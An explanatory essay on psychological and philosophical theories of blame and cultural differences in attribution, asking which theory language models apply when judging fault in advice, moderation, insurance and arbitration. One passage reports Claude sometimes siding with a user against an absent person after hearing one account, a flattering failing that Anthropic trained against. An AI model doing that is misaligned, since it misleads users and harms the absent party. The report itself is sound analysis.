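# Whose theory of blame should a language model use when judging responsibility?

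## What does it mean to blame someone, and when does a language model have to?

A theory of blame is a set of rules for deciding who deserves blame for a harmful event, and how much. Hardly anyone writes these rules down, but everyone who has taken a side in a quarrel, or read about a crash and blamed the driver, has applied some. The rules differ from person to person and, to some extent, from society to society. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions about fault for a very large number of people, and some help settle insurance claims and legal disputes. Their answers also apply a theory of blame, whether or not anyone chose it for them.

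In a hypothetical accident, a delivery driver near the end of a 14-hour shift reverses a van without checking behind it and injures a cyclist. The delivery firm set the shifts. The depot manager had heard that drivers were exhausted and did nothing about it.

Someone who asks whose fault an injury was may want to know what caused it, who is responsible for it, who deserves blame, or who should be punished or pay compensation. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

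### Cause, responsibility, blame and punishment

A causal attribution is a judgment of what brought an event about, and it does not yet say that anyone is to blame. The driver's failure to look caused the injury, but so did the long shift, the manager's inaction and the cyclist's choice of street. People do use the word "blame" for bare causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, though nobody holds it morally responsible. The two senses are harder to keep apart when the cause is a person. Chislenko's *Causal Blame* argues that blaming a person involves attending to that person as a cause, which helps explain why blame tends to exaggerate how much the person did to bring the event about. In the van case, the driver is easier to picture than the other causes, such as the shift rota.

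Responsibility means being answerable for an event. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on questions of fault, says responsibility requires a causal role and something more, such as having been able to prevent the harm. The cyclist was part of the cause but has nothing to answer for. The driver, the manager and the firm could each have prevented the injury, so all three are arguably responsible.

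Blame is the moral criticism that a person or group deserves for a bad event, and an excuse can reduce it. The driver may have to answer for the injury, explain it and apologise, and still deserve less criticism than a well-rested driver would, because nearly fourteen hours at work would dull anybody's attention.

Who should be punished or pay is another separate question, and the answer can differ between states. Verisk's *Winning the conversation*, a page advertising its software for insurance adjusters, contrasts California, where a driver who is 70% at fault can still recover damages, with Virginia, where being 1% at fault can rule out recovery. If an adjuster assigned the cyclist a small share of the fault, say for riding too close behind the van, the cyclist could lose all damages in Virginia but very little in California, even though people's opinion of the driver would be the same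 in both states.

Philosophers also distinguish judging that someone is blameworthy from actually blaming them. Some hold that blame is a judgment. Others identify it with an emotion such as resentment, with a desire or a changed attitude towards the wrongdoer, or with whatever serves as protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to the judgment view in which an accomplice sees that a partner's crime is wrong but admires the skill of it. The accomplice has made the judgment but does not seem to be blaming anyone. The philosopher Gary Watson complained that such accounts turn people who blame into "moral clerks, recording moral faults". That description fits a language model's task, since users ask it to judge who deserves blame, and it can judge the driver's conduct whether or not it is capable of resentment.

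To the person being judged, though, a verdict may well feel like blame. In *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, Ghezae, Yang and Yu (2025) treat blame as a speech act with a blamer, a target and a violation. Across five studies, they asked 1,316 Americans when a blamer has the standing to perform it. Participants granted little standing to blamers who had behaved badly themselves, but blamers who had never had occasion to break the rule in question generally kept theirs. A chatbot has never had occasion to reverse a van carelessly, but the blamers in these studies were people, so we can only guess whether the public would treat software the same way. If it would, people might resist a chatbot's verdict less than a colleague's.

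Three terms describe the ways of explaining what happened at the depot:

- A **dispositional attribution** explains an act by the person's character and traits: the driver did not look because the driver is careless.
- A **situational attribution** explains it by the circumstances: the driver did not look because the shift had gone on for almost fourteen hours.
- A **collective attribution** traces the event to a group or organisation and not to one of its members: the delivery firm injured the cyclist, by running its vans on exhausted drivers.

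None of these is enough by itself to assign blame. A situational explanation may excuse the driver and also show that the manager who let the situation continue is to blame.

### Same facts, different blame

Suppose two people read the accident report and accept everything in it. One thinks that anyone reversing a van owes it to people behind it to look first, that exhaustion was a reason to stop driving and no excuse for driving badly, and that a firm is nothing more than the people in it. This reader blames the driver almost entirely, and the manager a little. The other thinks that what people knew matters more than how directly they were involved in the accident. The manager knew, had time to think and did nothing, while the driver was the most tired and least powerful person involved. This reader puts most of the blame on the manager and the firm.

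Both readers understand the report, but they disagree about how far exhaustion excuses a person, whether failing to act is as bad as acting carelessly, and whether an organisation can deserve blame at all. Another hundred pages of evidence about the depot might not change either reader's view.

Trained readers also disagree, though less. Yu and colleagues wrote short stories with several people in them. In one, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside the first. The platoon leader knows about the workers and picks that building anyway; the soldier under him knows too. Two psychology experts graded how responsible and how blameworthy each person was, on a scale of none, low, medium and high, for these stories and for others drawn from real life. Their grades matched on 86.8% of the questions, which is high, but two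 people from the same profession still graded the same few sentences differently about 13% of the time. Some of those differences will be noise rather than differences in theory. Yu and colleagues kept only the 7,639 questions on which both experts agreed, which is a sensible way to get clean labels but removes the cases where theories of blame are most likely to give different answers.

### Where models are asked about fault

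Current uses of language models range from giving advice to making decisions. People can ignore a model's advice, but its decisions, such as removing a post or moving money, affect someone unless a person steps in.

People bring **personal quarrels** to a language model for advice. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026. After keeping only one per user, it found about 38,000 in which people wanted guidance about their own lives. Some 12% of those concerned relationships. Not all of these people wanted to know who was in the wrong, but Claude sometimes gave a verdict. A common failing was to agree outright that the absent person was at fault after hearing only the user's account. Therapists quoted in *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026)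 describe clients who treat chatbots as neutral judges and then cite the answers against their partners. Steven Buchwald, who runs a counselling practice in Manhattan, recommends that they instead ask what they might be missing.

Before chatbots, many people took such quarrels to r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum that now has more than 24 million members. A poster describes a conflict and asks whether he or she was in the wrong, and readers vote on whether the poster, the other side, everyone or nobody was at fault. Because each post provides one party's account of a dispute and a crowd's verdict on it, the forum is a common source of test cases for language models. Yu and colleagues took their real-life stories from it, though they rewrote the posts and used their own experts' grades.

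In **workplace complaints**, too, models mostly advise, often just one side. The driver in the van case, facing a disciplinary hearing, might well ask a chatbot to draft the reply, which would have to say something about whose fault the accident was. *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* (Gordon, 2026) describes employees using AI this way, both for grievances and for answers to disciplinary allegations. In a survey reported in Irwin Mitchell's *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints*, 60% of human-resources managers suspected AI involvement in at least one grievance, and 52% said that AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve. Nobody checked these suspicions against the drafts. Employers also have AI tools, which can map out an investigation provided that a human investigator reviews the result, according to Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations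 2026* (2026).

Models decide most often in **content moderation**. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is cutting back on outside moderators and testing tools built on language models to enforce its rules, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, says models have already replaced half of human review requests, and that the plan is to reach nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. People still make the weightier decisions, such as those on account appeals and reports to the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. Whether a post breaks a rule often depends on what the poster meant. Someone who repeats an insult to condemn it types the same words as the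 person who first used it. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and a system that misses these can punish the victim.

**Insurance** comes closest to the van case. Suncorp (2025), an insurer in Australia and New Zealand, announced a tool that reads the documents in a motor claim to determine which party was at fault and how much each should contribute to the settlement. Suncorp says this lets claims managers concentrate on more complex claims, which suggests that the tool's answer usually stands in simple ones. Verisk sells a more limited tool, which suggests a range of liability for a human adjuster to use in negotiation. Neither tool should be taken as typical of the industry. Regulators' surveys of US insurers, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *How AI is changing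 the insurance claims process*, found that more than 70% of car, home and health insurers were using, planning or exploring AI, but the uses listed for claims are analysing photographs, estimating settlement values and spotting fraud, not determining fault.

In legal work, the same system can do either job. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) introduced a system for disputes that the parties have agreed to settle privately, using only documents. The AI drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator revises it where necessary and issues the binding award. Both sides must consent. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had yet to produce its first award by March 2026. The association's *Resolution Simulator* applies the same reasoning to documents uploaded by one party and returns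 a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part, and the result is not binding.

Advice can become a decision without anyone saying so. A Canadian court set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. In response to the ruling, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how much reliance is too much and how anyone would detect it. Still, the distinction between advice and decisions helps show when a model *has* to blame someone. A chatbot that hears about the van case from the driver's spouse can lay out several views or ask what the manager knew, but a claims tool has to produce percentages, which commit it to a view of how much the fourteen hours count.

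### How a model gets a theory that nobody wrote down

A chatbot usually acquires its habits of blame in two rounds of training, neither of which requires anyone to state a theory. In the first, engineers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Much of that text assigns fault, including court judgments, crash reports, advice columns and forum arguments. If news stories about vans and cyclists usually discuss the driver and seldom the shift rota, a model that predicts them well will tend to focus on the driver first. In the second round, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the model is trained to produce more answers of that kind. A rater who sees two replies about the van case, one hard on the driver and one that brings in the manager, may choose the second because it seems kinder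 or more thorough, or because the rater once worked shifts like that. After many thousands of such choices, the model leans towards some excuses and away from others, even though nobody wrote or requested a rule about exhaustion.

The grader can be a model instead of a person. To make Claude less inclined to flatter people who ask about their relationships, Anthropic had it write two responses to each of many invented situations, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's conduct. Those principles make part of the standard visible. But Anthropic's measure of flattery covers willingness to push back, steadiness when challenged, proportionate praise and frankness, and a model could show all four whether it blamed the driver, the manager or the firm.

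More specialised systems learn from past rulings. The American Arbitration Association trained its arbitrator on its own construction awards, then refined it with expert-labelled examples. Years before its present tool, Suncorp tested IBM's Watson system on accident liability and gave it 15,000 old claim files to learn from, according to iTnews' *Suncorp tests Watson AI for accident liability*. Old files record what adjusters did, whatever their reasons. Verisk, which sells a remedy for the problem, says that overloaded adjusters in the United States too often put the entire loss on their own customer because that is the quickest way to close a file. A system trained on such files would learn this shortcut and apply it as if it were a judgment about who was at fault.

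## How do people get from a harmful event to a judgment of blame?

Most people try to answer certain questions before they blame anyone. An insurance adjuster who puts a whole loss on one driver to close a file quickly has skipped them. Psychologists disagree about what the questions are, whether people take them in a fixed order, and whether the answers produce the verdict or only justify one that people had already reached. Their theories also help show where two people who agree on the facts can disagree about blame.

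### The Path Model

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, give a detailed account of the steps, which they call the Path Model. An observer goes through them roughly as follows:

1. Norm violation. The observer notices something that breaks a norm, such as a smashed window or an injured cyclist.
2. Cause. The observer asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be sad or angry but has no one to blame.
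3. Intentionality. The observer judges whether that person or group brought the event about on purpose.
4. Reasons, or obligation and capacity. If the event was intentional, the observer considers the reasons for it: self-defence can remove nearly all the blame, while greed or revenge adds to it. If it was unintentional, the observer considers whether the person should have prevented it (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it, and without obligation and capacity there is no blame.

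Earlier theorists already held that people blame intentional harm more. The Path Model's new claim is that the judgment of intention also determines what the observer needs to find out next. If the driver never meant to injure the cyclist, asking for the driver's reasons for doing so makes no sense.

In the van case, the cyclist's injury breaks a norm, the driver caused it, and nothing suggests it was intentional. Obligation is easy to establish, since everyone knows that drivers must watch for people around them. Most of the disagreement will be about capacity. Exhaustion counts in the driver's favour, but checking a mirror takes a second, and perhaps the driver could have refused to go on. The observer has to decide which of these alternatives were reasonably open, and small details can affect that decision. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for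 a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the precaution of putting on seat belts. Mentioning in the accident report that the van had a reversing camera might have the same effect.

The manager is harder to place because the manager took no physical part in the injury. The Path Model allows omissions to count as causes, and even a modest causal contribution is enough to raise the question of intention. The answer depends on which event the observer starts from, and the Path Model does not determine that. The manager did not intend the injury, so an observer who starts there will ask about prevention. This counts against the manager, because people expect more prevention from those higher up a hierarchy and this manager knew about the exhaustion. But the manager may have ignored the reports on purpose. An observer who starts from that decision will ask about reasons, and will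 probably judge a manager who was saving money more harshly than one who was afraid of being fired.

Malle and his co-authors tested the order of the steps in two ways. In one set of studies, participants read about a harmful event and could ask whatever they liked before deciding who was to blame. They mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew that somebody had caused the event, then about reasons once they knew it was intentional. The pattern was less consistent for accidents, where participants often asked whether someone could have prevented the event but also asked about background and other people's involvement. In the other set, the researchers offered particular kinds of information, and participants accepted the predicted kind fastest and most often, even with only two seconds to decide.

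A further experiment tested whether people follow different steps when judging intentional and unintentional harm. Participants read a sentence such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and judged how much blame Eric deserved. They then learned either whether he could have prevented it or what his reason was. A reason implies that he did it deliberately, so participants who learned one had to reconsider whether the harm was an accident. They took longer to revise their judgments in those cases, even when the researchers gave reasons far more often than information about prevention, so surprise does not explain the delay.

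The researchers who proposed the model also ran these tests, which are better evidence of the order in which people want information than of how much each piece affects their judgment. People also skip steps when the answers are obvious. If they hear that a man forgot his wife's birthday, they can already infer that he didn't do it on purpose and that he had an obligation to remember. Similarly, a headline such as "Van driver reverses into cyclist" gives readers a cause before they think to look for others.

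### Older sequences: Shaver and Weiner

The Path Model developed from earlier theories that also describe blame as a series of stages. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) summarises two of the best known. Kelly Shaver's theory (1985) moves from cause to responsibility to blame. The observer first establishes that the person caused the harm, then that the person knowingly and voluntarily did something wrong, and blames the person only after rejecting any excuse or justification. In Bernard Weiner's theory (1995), the observer asks whether a person or something impersonal caused the harm, then how much control the person had over it, then whether there were mitigating circumstances.

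In Weiner's theory, blame depends largely on whether the person could have controlled the cause of the harm. In studies he reviewed, people did not blame someone for obesity caused by an uncontrollable medical condition, but they might if the person had not tried a change of diet that would have helped. By the same reasoning, an observer would blame the van driver more if the tiredness came from staying up to watch films, which the driver could control, than if it came from a rota that left no time to sleep.

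Both sequences include a stage of responsibility, which Malle and colleagues drop because they find the word "hopelessly equivocal". Other researchers had used it to mean causing something, intending it, having a duty to prevent it, or being to blame. The idea remains in the Path Model under more specific names. For example, someone who kills in self-defence is answerable for an intentional act but has a good reason for it.

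Shaver proposed his sequence as a standard, not as a description of how everybody judges, and he expected judgments that departed from it to contain more errors. Alicke objects that such theories prescribe how a rational observer should judge but do little to explain how people actually judge. These theories also share the testable assumption that people are blamed only for harms they have caused.

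### Cushman's two processes

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar and skid on the same snowy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter kills a girl playing in the snow. Under the Massachusetts law Cushman describes, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison, although they seem to have behaved equally badly.

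Cushman tested which facts affect which judgments by writing eight stories and varying three things in each. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the metal burns the hand or the partner happens to let go in time. This gave eight versions of each story. Volunteers on a website each rated eight stories on a seven-point scale, and 160 people answered each question. The table gives the share of the variation between versions of a story that each factor explained.

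| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Beliefs mattered most for all four questions, but the result mattered about seven times as much for blame and punishment as for wrongness. Participants also blamed people who tried to cause harm and failed. Beliefs and desires made about as much difference in the versions where nobody got hurt as in those where somebody did. If causing harm were a precondition for blame, as the older sequences imply, beliefs and desires should have made a difference only when somebody got hurt.

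Cushman then changed the harmless ending so that the partner still lets go in time but gets burned picking up another piece of hot metal. Participants blamed people like Jenny markedly less in this version than when nobody got hurt, even though Jenny's actions and intentions were the same in both. Whether the person had caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame, while judgments of wrongness changed little.

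He explains this as a competition between two processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider what the person believed and wanted. When the partner gets burned by other metal, people look for the cause and clear Jenny. When nobody gets burned, there is no harm to trace, so they judge her mainly by her bad intentions. Judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on the second process, while blame and punishment depend on both.

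This may explain why the two readers disagreed about the van. Searching back from the injured cyclist leads to the driver first, while examining what people knew leads to the manager. Each reader may be giving more weight to a different process. The same account suggests that if the van had stopped a few centimetres short of the cyclist, people would think the driver's behaviour nearly as wrong but would blame the driver less.

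These percentages are specific to the stories, though, and would change if the harm were more serious or the intentions less clear. The stories also leave out carelessness. Jenny either expects the burn or doesn't, and no version specifies whether she should have expected it. Malle and colleagues object that Cushman's account predicts only a little blame for any unintended harm, when the amount actually depends on what the person should and could have done. How much people blame the van driver, for example, depends on both.

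### Alicke's culpable control

Alicke reverses the order, arguing that the wish to blame shapes how people judge the evidence. In his culpable control model, people do consider whether the person chose the act, whether the act caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw it. But they also react immediately, and only half consciously, to the event and the people in it, including to things that aren't evidence, such as a person's looks or reputation. A negative reaction makes them want to blame the person, and they then read the evidence in a way that supports blame, which Alicke calls blame validation. They exaggerate how much control the person had, accept weaker proof, or look for facts that fit. In his view, people blame by default and often make too little allowance for excuses.

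If he is right, readers will cite the same report to support different judgments. One who dislikes delivery vans will find it obvious that the driver could have looked, while one who dislikes large employers will find it obvious that the rota caused the accident.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992). Participants read about a man who speeds and has an accident to which other things also contribute. In one version he is hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine, and in the other to hide his parents' anniversary present. Participants more often named him as the main cause when he wanted to hide cocaine. His motive did not change how the accident happened, so the result suggests that disapproval affected even the judgment of cause, which comes near the beginning in every stage theory.

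Malle and colleagues reply that the motive might be evidence, because a man with cocaine to hide may drive faster or pay less attention. Alicke did not measure whether participants assumed so. Alicke and Zell (2009) tried to rule this out by describing a likeable or an unpleasant person using facts unconnected with the accident. Participants blamed the unpleasant person more for accidentally hitting a cyclist with his car, but they may have taken his rudeness earlier in the day as a sign of careless driving. In another study, character affected blame when each participant judged one person, but not when each judged a good and a bad person side by side. Perhaps participants who compared the two noticed their bias and corrected it, or perhaps they realized that character could not have caused the harm, since both people had caused the same harm.

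*A Theory of Blame* reports four studies in which Monroe and Malle tested more directly whether people want to blame. Participants made a first judgment from a short description and then learned something new, for example that the act was accidental, that the person had a good or a bad reason, or that the harm was preventable. If people want to blame, they should increase their blame more readily than they reduce it. Participants revised their judgments about equally in both directions, and their average level of blame ended up the same as that of a control group that received all the information at once.

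That is hard to reconcile with the idea that blame is always the default. But the people in such stories are strangers, and participants have little reason to dislike them. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a later study by the same two researchers that asked Americans with strong party loyalties about wrongdoers from their own side and the other. Learning that an act was accidental, or that there was a good reason for it, reduced blame less when the wrongdoer was from the other side. The wish to blame seems to depend on who is judging whom, and quarrels between couples or colleagues are more like the partisan study than the stories about strangers. FORRT's *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control* records a failed replication of a 2011 study by Alicke, which is a reason for some caution about his line of research but does not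 bear directly on the cocaine experiment.

### The outcome effect

The outcome effect is the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when it turns out badly. Hal and Peter are an example, and philosophers discuss such pairs as cases of moral luck. The effect is small on average. A meta-analysis by Robbennolt (2000), cited by Malle and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, and only 0.08 between severity and responsibility, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

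Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, examined why people blame someone more when the same conduct leads to harm. In their main story, a mother running a bath for her two-year-old tells him to stand by the tub and leaves for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version, she returns to find him drowned. In the other, he is still standing where she left him. Among 196 Americans who each read one version, the mother whose son drowned received more blame, by 0.39 standard deviations, and more punishment, by 0.79. But when 95 other people read both versions, 87% blamed the two mothers equally, while only 64% assigned them equal punishment.

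Most people do not seem to believe, when they think about it, that a bad result makes someone more blameworthy, yet they judge as if it did when they see one case alone. This may be because the result changes how they see the risk. Kneer and Machery asked 566 people about one of two mothers, Anna or Beth. Participants thought the two mothers had known and believed much the same things. But those who read that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for those who read that he was safe. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have seen a high probability of an accident, meaning that she was negligent.

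A second story gave similar results. A toymaker buys paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead and doesn't test the paint. In one version three children die, and in the other none do. Once Kneer and Machery controlled for how probable participants thought the outcome was and how negligent they thought the toymaker was, they could no longer detect an effect of the deaths on blame, though they still found one on punishment. Blame therefore behaved like wrongness here, which conflicts with Cushman's grouping of blame with punishment.

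Part of the conflict may come from what researchers chose to vary. Most studies vary intention and outcome but leave out negligence, so participants have to guess at it, and the outcome is an obvious clue (Nobes, 2023). *They should have known better* describes two studies that asked directly about a driver's negligence. The outcome affected blame only slightly, and largely by changing how negligent the driver seemed. Most participants assigned severe punishment only if the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad.

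Malle and colleagues think it is often reasonable to judge someone more negligent because of how things turned out. Outside experiments, observers rarely know how careful a person was, and worse accidents usually follow from greater carelessness. Kneer and Machery are more doubtful, because law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk a person should have recognised beforehand, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how likely it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

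A small calculation shows how far each side can be right. Suppose a reader of the accident report thinks it equally likely that reversing blind out of this depot injures someone 1% or 5% of the time. The reader's estimate of the risk is then 3%. An injury is five times as probable if the true figure is 5%, so after learning of one, the reader should favour that figure by five to one and raise the estimate to about 4.3%. This revision is reasonable, but it makes the driver more negligent only if the driver could have known the true risk. A driver new to the depot might have known no more than the reader did. If the report had stated the risk, the injury would not have changed the reader's estimate.

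The side-by-side comparison of Anna and Beth is inconclusive. People who see both mothers take the same risk may be correcting for hindsight, or they may have noticed that the different outcomes are no longer evidence that one mother was more careless. A minority still blamed the two differently, and over a third punished them differently. Some of them may think that killing someone deserves a heavier response than nearly killing someone, whatever the risk was. That is a moral view, which better estimates of probability would not correct.

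### What the theories leave open

Even if psychologists agreed on the steps, an observer could not reach a verdict by following them without some further assumptions. People take most of these from the society they live in. A language model that names a culprit has in effect made them too, whether or not it represents them separately inside. There are four main ones:

- Which norms count. Every sequence starts when someone notices a violation. If a 14-hour shift is itself a violation, the firm was at fault before anyone got hurt. If it is normal for the trade, the inquiry starts with the injury and soon arrives at the driver.
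- Which excuses count. An observer has to decide what exhaustion, an order from above or fear of losing a job is worth, and how much milder to be when nobody intended the harm, which varies between societies. Some laws accept almost no excuse. Alicke gives the example of strict liability, under which the manager of a food plant can be legally responsible for tainted meat despite having taken every precaution.
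- How heavily outcomes weigh. The driver's failure to look is the same whether the cyclist gets a bruise, dies or jumps clear. An observer can let the result affect punishment only, or blame as well, or neither, except as evidence of carelessness.
- Who can be a bearer of blame. For Malle and colleagues, it has to be someone who can understand norms and adjust their behaviour to them, which excludes infants and leaves a 12-year-old somewhere in between. They allow groups as well as individuals. A reader who does not will have to divide the firm's share among the manager, the directors and whoever wrote the rota, or put it back on the driver.

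## Do some cultures blame the situation where others blame the person?

The best-known claim about how societies differ in judging conduct is that Americans explain what people do mainly by their character, while people in India and East Asia give more weight to the circumstances. Psychologists have reasonable evidence for this difference, although the evidence is patchier than textbooks suggest. They have much less evidence that the difference makes anyone more lenient. A reader in Seoul may be more likely than a reader in Los Angeles to put the van accident down to the 14-hour shift, but would not necessarily go easier on the driver.

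### Early studies in India, China and the United States

In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller asked children and adults in the United States and India why other people had behaved badly. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook, she took the explanations that cited either the person or the situation and calculated the share that cited personality or attitudes. That share was higher among American adults than among Hindu adults. According to Lumen Learning's textbook, children of 8 and 11 in the two countries did not differ, and the gap appeared only among 15-year-olds and adults. That suggests people learn these habits of explanation as they grow up. But the measure doesn't show whether Indian adults thought less about character or just more about circumstances, because either would lower the share.

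The second founding study began with a shooting at an American university, where Gang Lu, a Chinese physics student, killed his supervisor and several other people. According to Lumen Learning, Kaiping Peng noticed that Chinese-language newspapers dwelt on Lu's circumstances, such as his bad relations with his supervisor and the easy availability of guns, unlike the English-language campus papers that his colleague Michael Morris had read. *Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) then compared how the *New York Times* and the *World Journal*, a Chinese-language newspaper that circulates in the United States, covered Lu and an American postal worker who had shot his boss. The *Times* wrote more about the killers' characters, and the *World Journal* more about their situations.

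Newspapers have house styles, so Morris and Peng also surveyed individuals. They listed 28 possible causes from the coverage, nine in the killer's character and 19 in his circumstances, and asked American and Chinese physics graduate students to rate the importance of each. The Americans gave more weight to character and less to circumstances than the Chinese students did. The two groups also differed over whether a change in the killers' situations might have prevented the murders. In a further study, Chinese high-school students were more inclined than Americans to attribute a fish's movements to the other fish around it, though the two groups explained purely physical events in much the same way.

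### Seoul and Los Angeles

Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, found a very large difference between Seoul and Los Angeles. They recruited 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles and read them six short stories. In one, a man steals a stranger's money. In another, a man beats his wife to vent his frustration over something he knows was not her fault. Participants rated the cause of each act from 1 (completely the kind of person he is) to 9 (completely the situation). The average was 7.06 in Seoul and 3.40 in Los Angeles. For the wife-beating, it was 6.85 and 2.48. Participants in Seoul were also much more likely to think that most people would have done the same in that situation.

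Despite this, participants in the two cities judged the acts almost equally wrong. On another nine-point scale, where 1 meant extremely bad, the averages were 2.01 in Seoul and 1.98 in Los Angeles. Ratings differed for only one of the six stories, in which a man hits a friend who hurt him by accident. Participants in Seoul thought this less wrong. Overall, the two groups also did not differ in how much they expected each man's reputation to suffer. Holbrook and his co-authors suggest that a reputation is useful whatever caused the act, because someone whose situation led him to steal may well face the same situation again.

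Within each city, too, people who blamed circumstances for an act did not reliably think it less wrong. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.23 in Los Angeles, the direction expected if circumstances excuse an act, and −0.10 in Seoul. With samples this small, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

Circumstances may still affect moral judgment in Seoul and Los Angeles. Everyone thought the acts were very bad, so their ratings had little room to differ at the bottom of the scale. The stories also deliberately gave none of the six men a good excuse, such as exhaustion or orders. And participants rated wrongness, not blame, though Cushman's welding stories showed that the two judgments can differ. Participants in Seoul and Los Angeles might have agreed that the van driver acted wrongly but disagreed about how much criticism the driver deserved.

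The study's main purpose was to test whether people judge an act less harshly when it happens far away, happened long ago, or has the approval of local leaders. They did in both cities. Distance in space and time made more difference in Seoul, which might mean that people who attend to circumstances let them affect moral judgment after all. But leaders' approval is also a circumstance, and it made no more difference in Seoul than in Los Angeles. Earlier research also found an unusually large effect of distance in a Ukrainian town, where nobody has shown that people favour situational explanations.

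### Where the difference might come from

The usual explanation is that people in different societies have different ideas of what a self is. Someone with an **independent self-concept** sees people as separate agents whose behaviour expresses their inner qualities. Someone with an **interdependent self-concept** sees people as part of their relationships and groups, so that behaviour comes partly from the person and partly from their surroundings. Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025), in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, trace this distinction to work by Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama in 1991. A person who feels that family, colleagues and superiors shape most of his own day will readily suppose that the rota shaped the driver's day.

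Researchers measure self-concepts by asking people how much they agree with statements on topics such as enjoying being different from others or making sacrifices for their group. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these questionnaires often don't show the expected difference between East and West. One reason may be that the statements refer to "others" in general, while the ties that matter in interdependent societies may be those with a few close people.

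Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) offer a broader explanation in *Culture and Systems of Thought*. They argue that East Asians tend to think holistically, attending to a whole scene and the relations within it, while Westerners tend to think analytically, separating an object from its surroundings and classifying it. If so, the difference should extend well beyond judgments of people. This seems to conflict with Morris and Peng's finding that Chinese and American students explained physical events alike.

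A third possibility is that societies disagree about who or what can act. Morris, Menon and Ames argue in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* that Americans ascribe agency mainly to individuals, while people elsewhere also ascribe it to groups, gods or fate. When an American researcher classifies an explanation as "situational", the person who gave it may therefore have been attributing the event to a different agent, such as the firm.

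For *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany*, Bender, Spada and colleagues (2012) gave short stories to 65 students at a school in Tonga, a Polynesian kingdom, and 254 at a school in Germany. On measures of self-concept, the Tongans scored much higher than the Germans on interdependence and almost exactly the same on independence. In one pair of stories, Tom drops and breaks a present, either because a boy pushes him or because he stumbles. On a scale from 0 to 4, the Tongans' average rating for the responsibility of circumstances was 2.25, and the Germans' was 1.58. The Tongans also divided responsibility more evenly between Tom and the boy, whichever of them had caused the fall.

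In another story, a sudden storm ruins a party, and the pattern reversed. The Germans held circumstances more responsible than the Tongans did (3.09 against 2.02), while many of the Tongans thought that God had sent the storm and so held someone responsible for it. The two groups disagreed about what counts as a circumstance, so a researcher who sorts explanations into "person" and "situation" has to side with one of them.

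### How far the difference holds

People all over the world explain behaviour by character, according to a review by Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999). East Asians differ mainly in also giving more weight to context and in thinking that character can change. They are more likely than Westerners to avoid the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to overrate character and underrate circumstances, as long as the pressures on a person are easy to see. Early summaries made stronger claims. *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that the error "fails to occur" in India, China and Japan.

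Experiments with essays illustrate that last condition. Researchers tell participants that someone had to write in favour of a particular position, then ask what the writer really believes. Both Koreans and Americans tend to assume that the writer agrees with the essay, even though the writer had no choice. If participants first have to write such an essay themselves, Koreans assume this less than Americans do. Korean and American readers might therefore judge a driver similarly if an accident report only lists the driver's hours, but differ more if it describes the fourteenth hour in detail.

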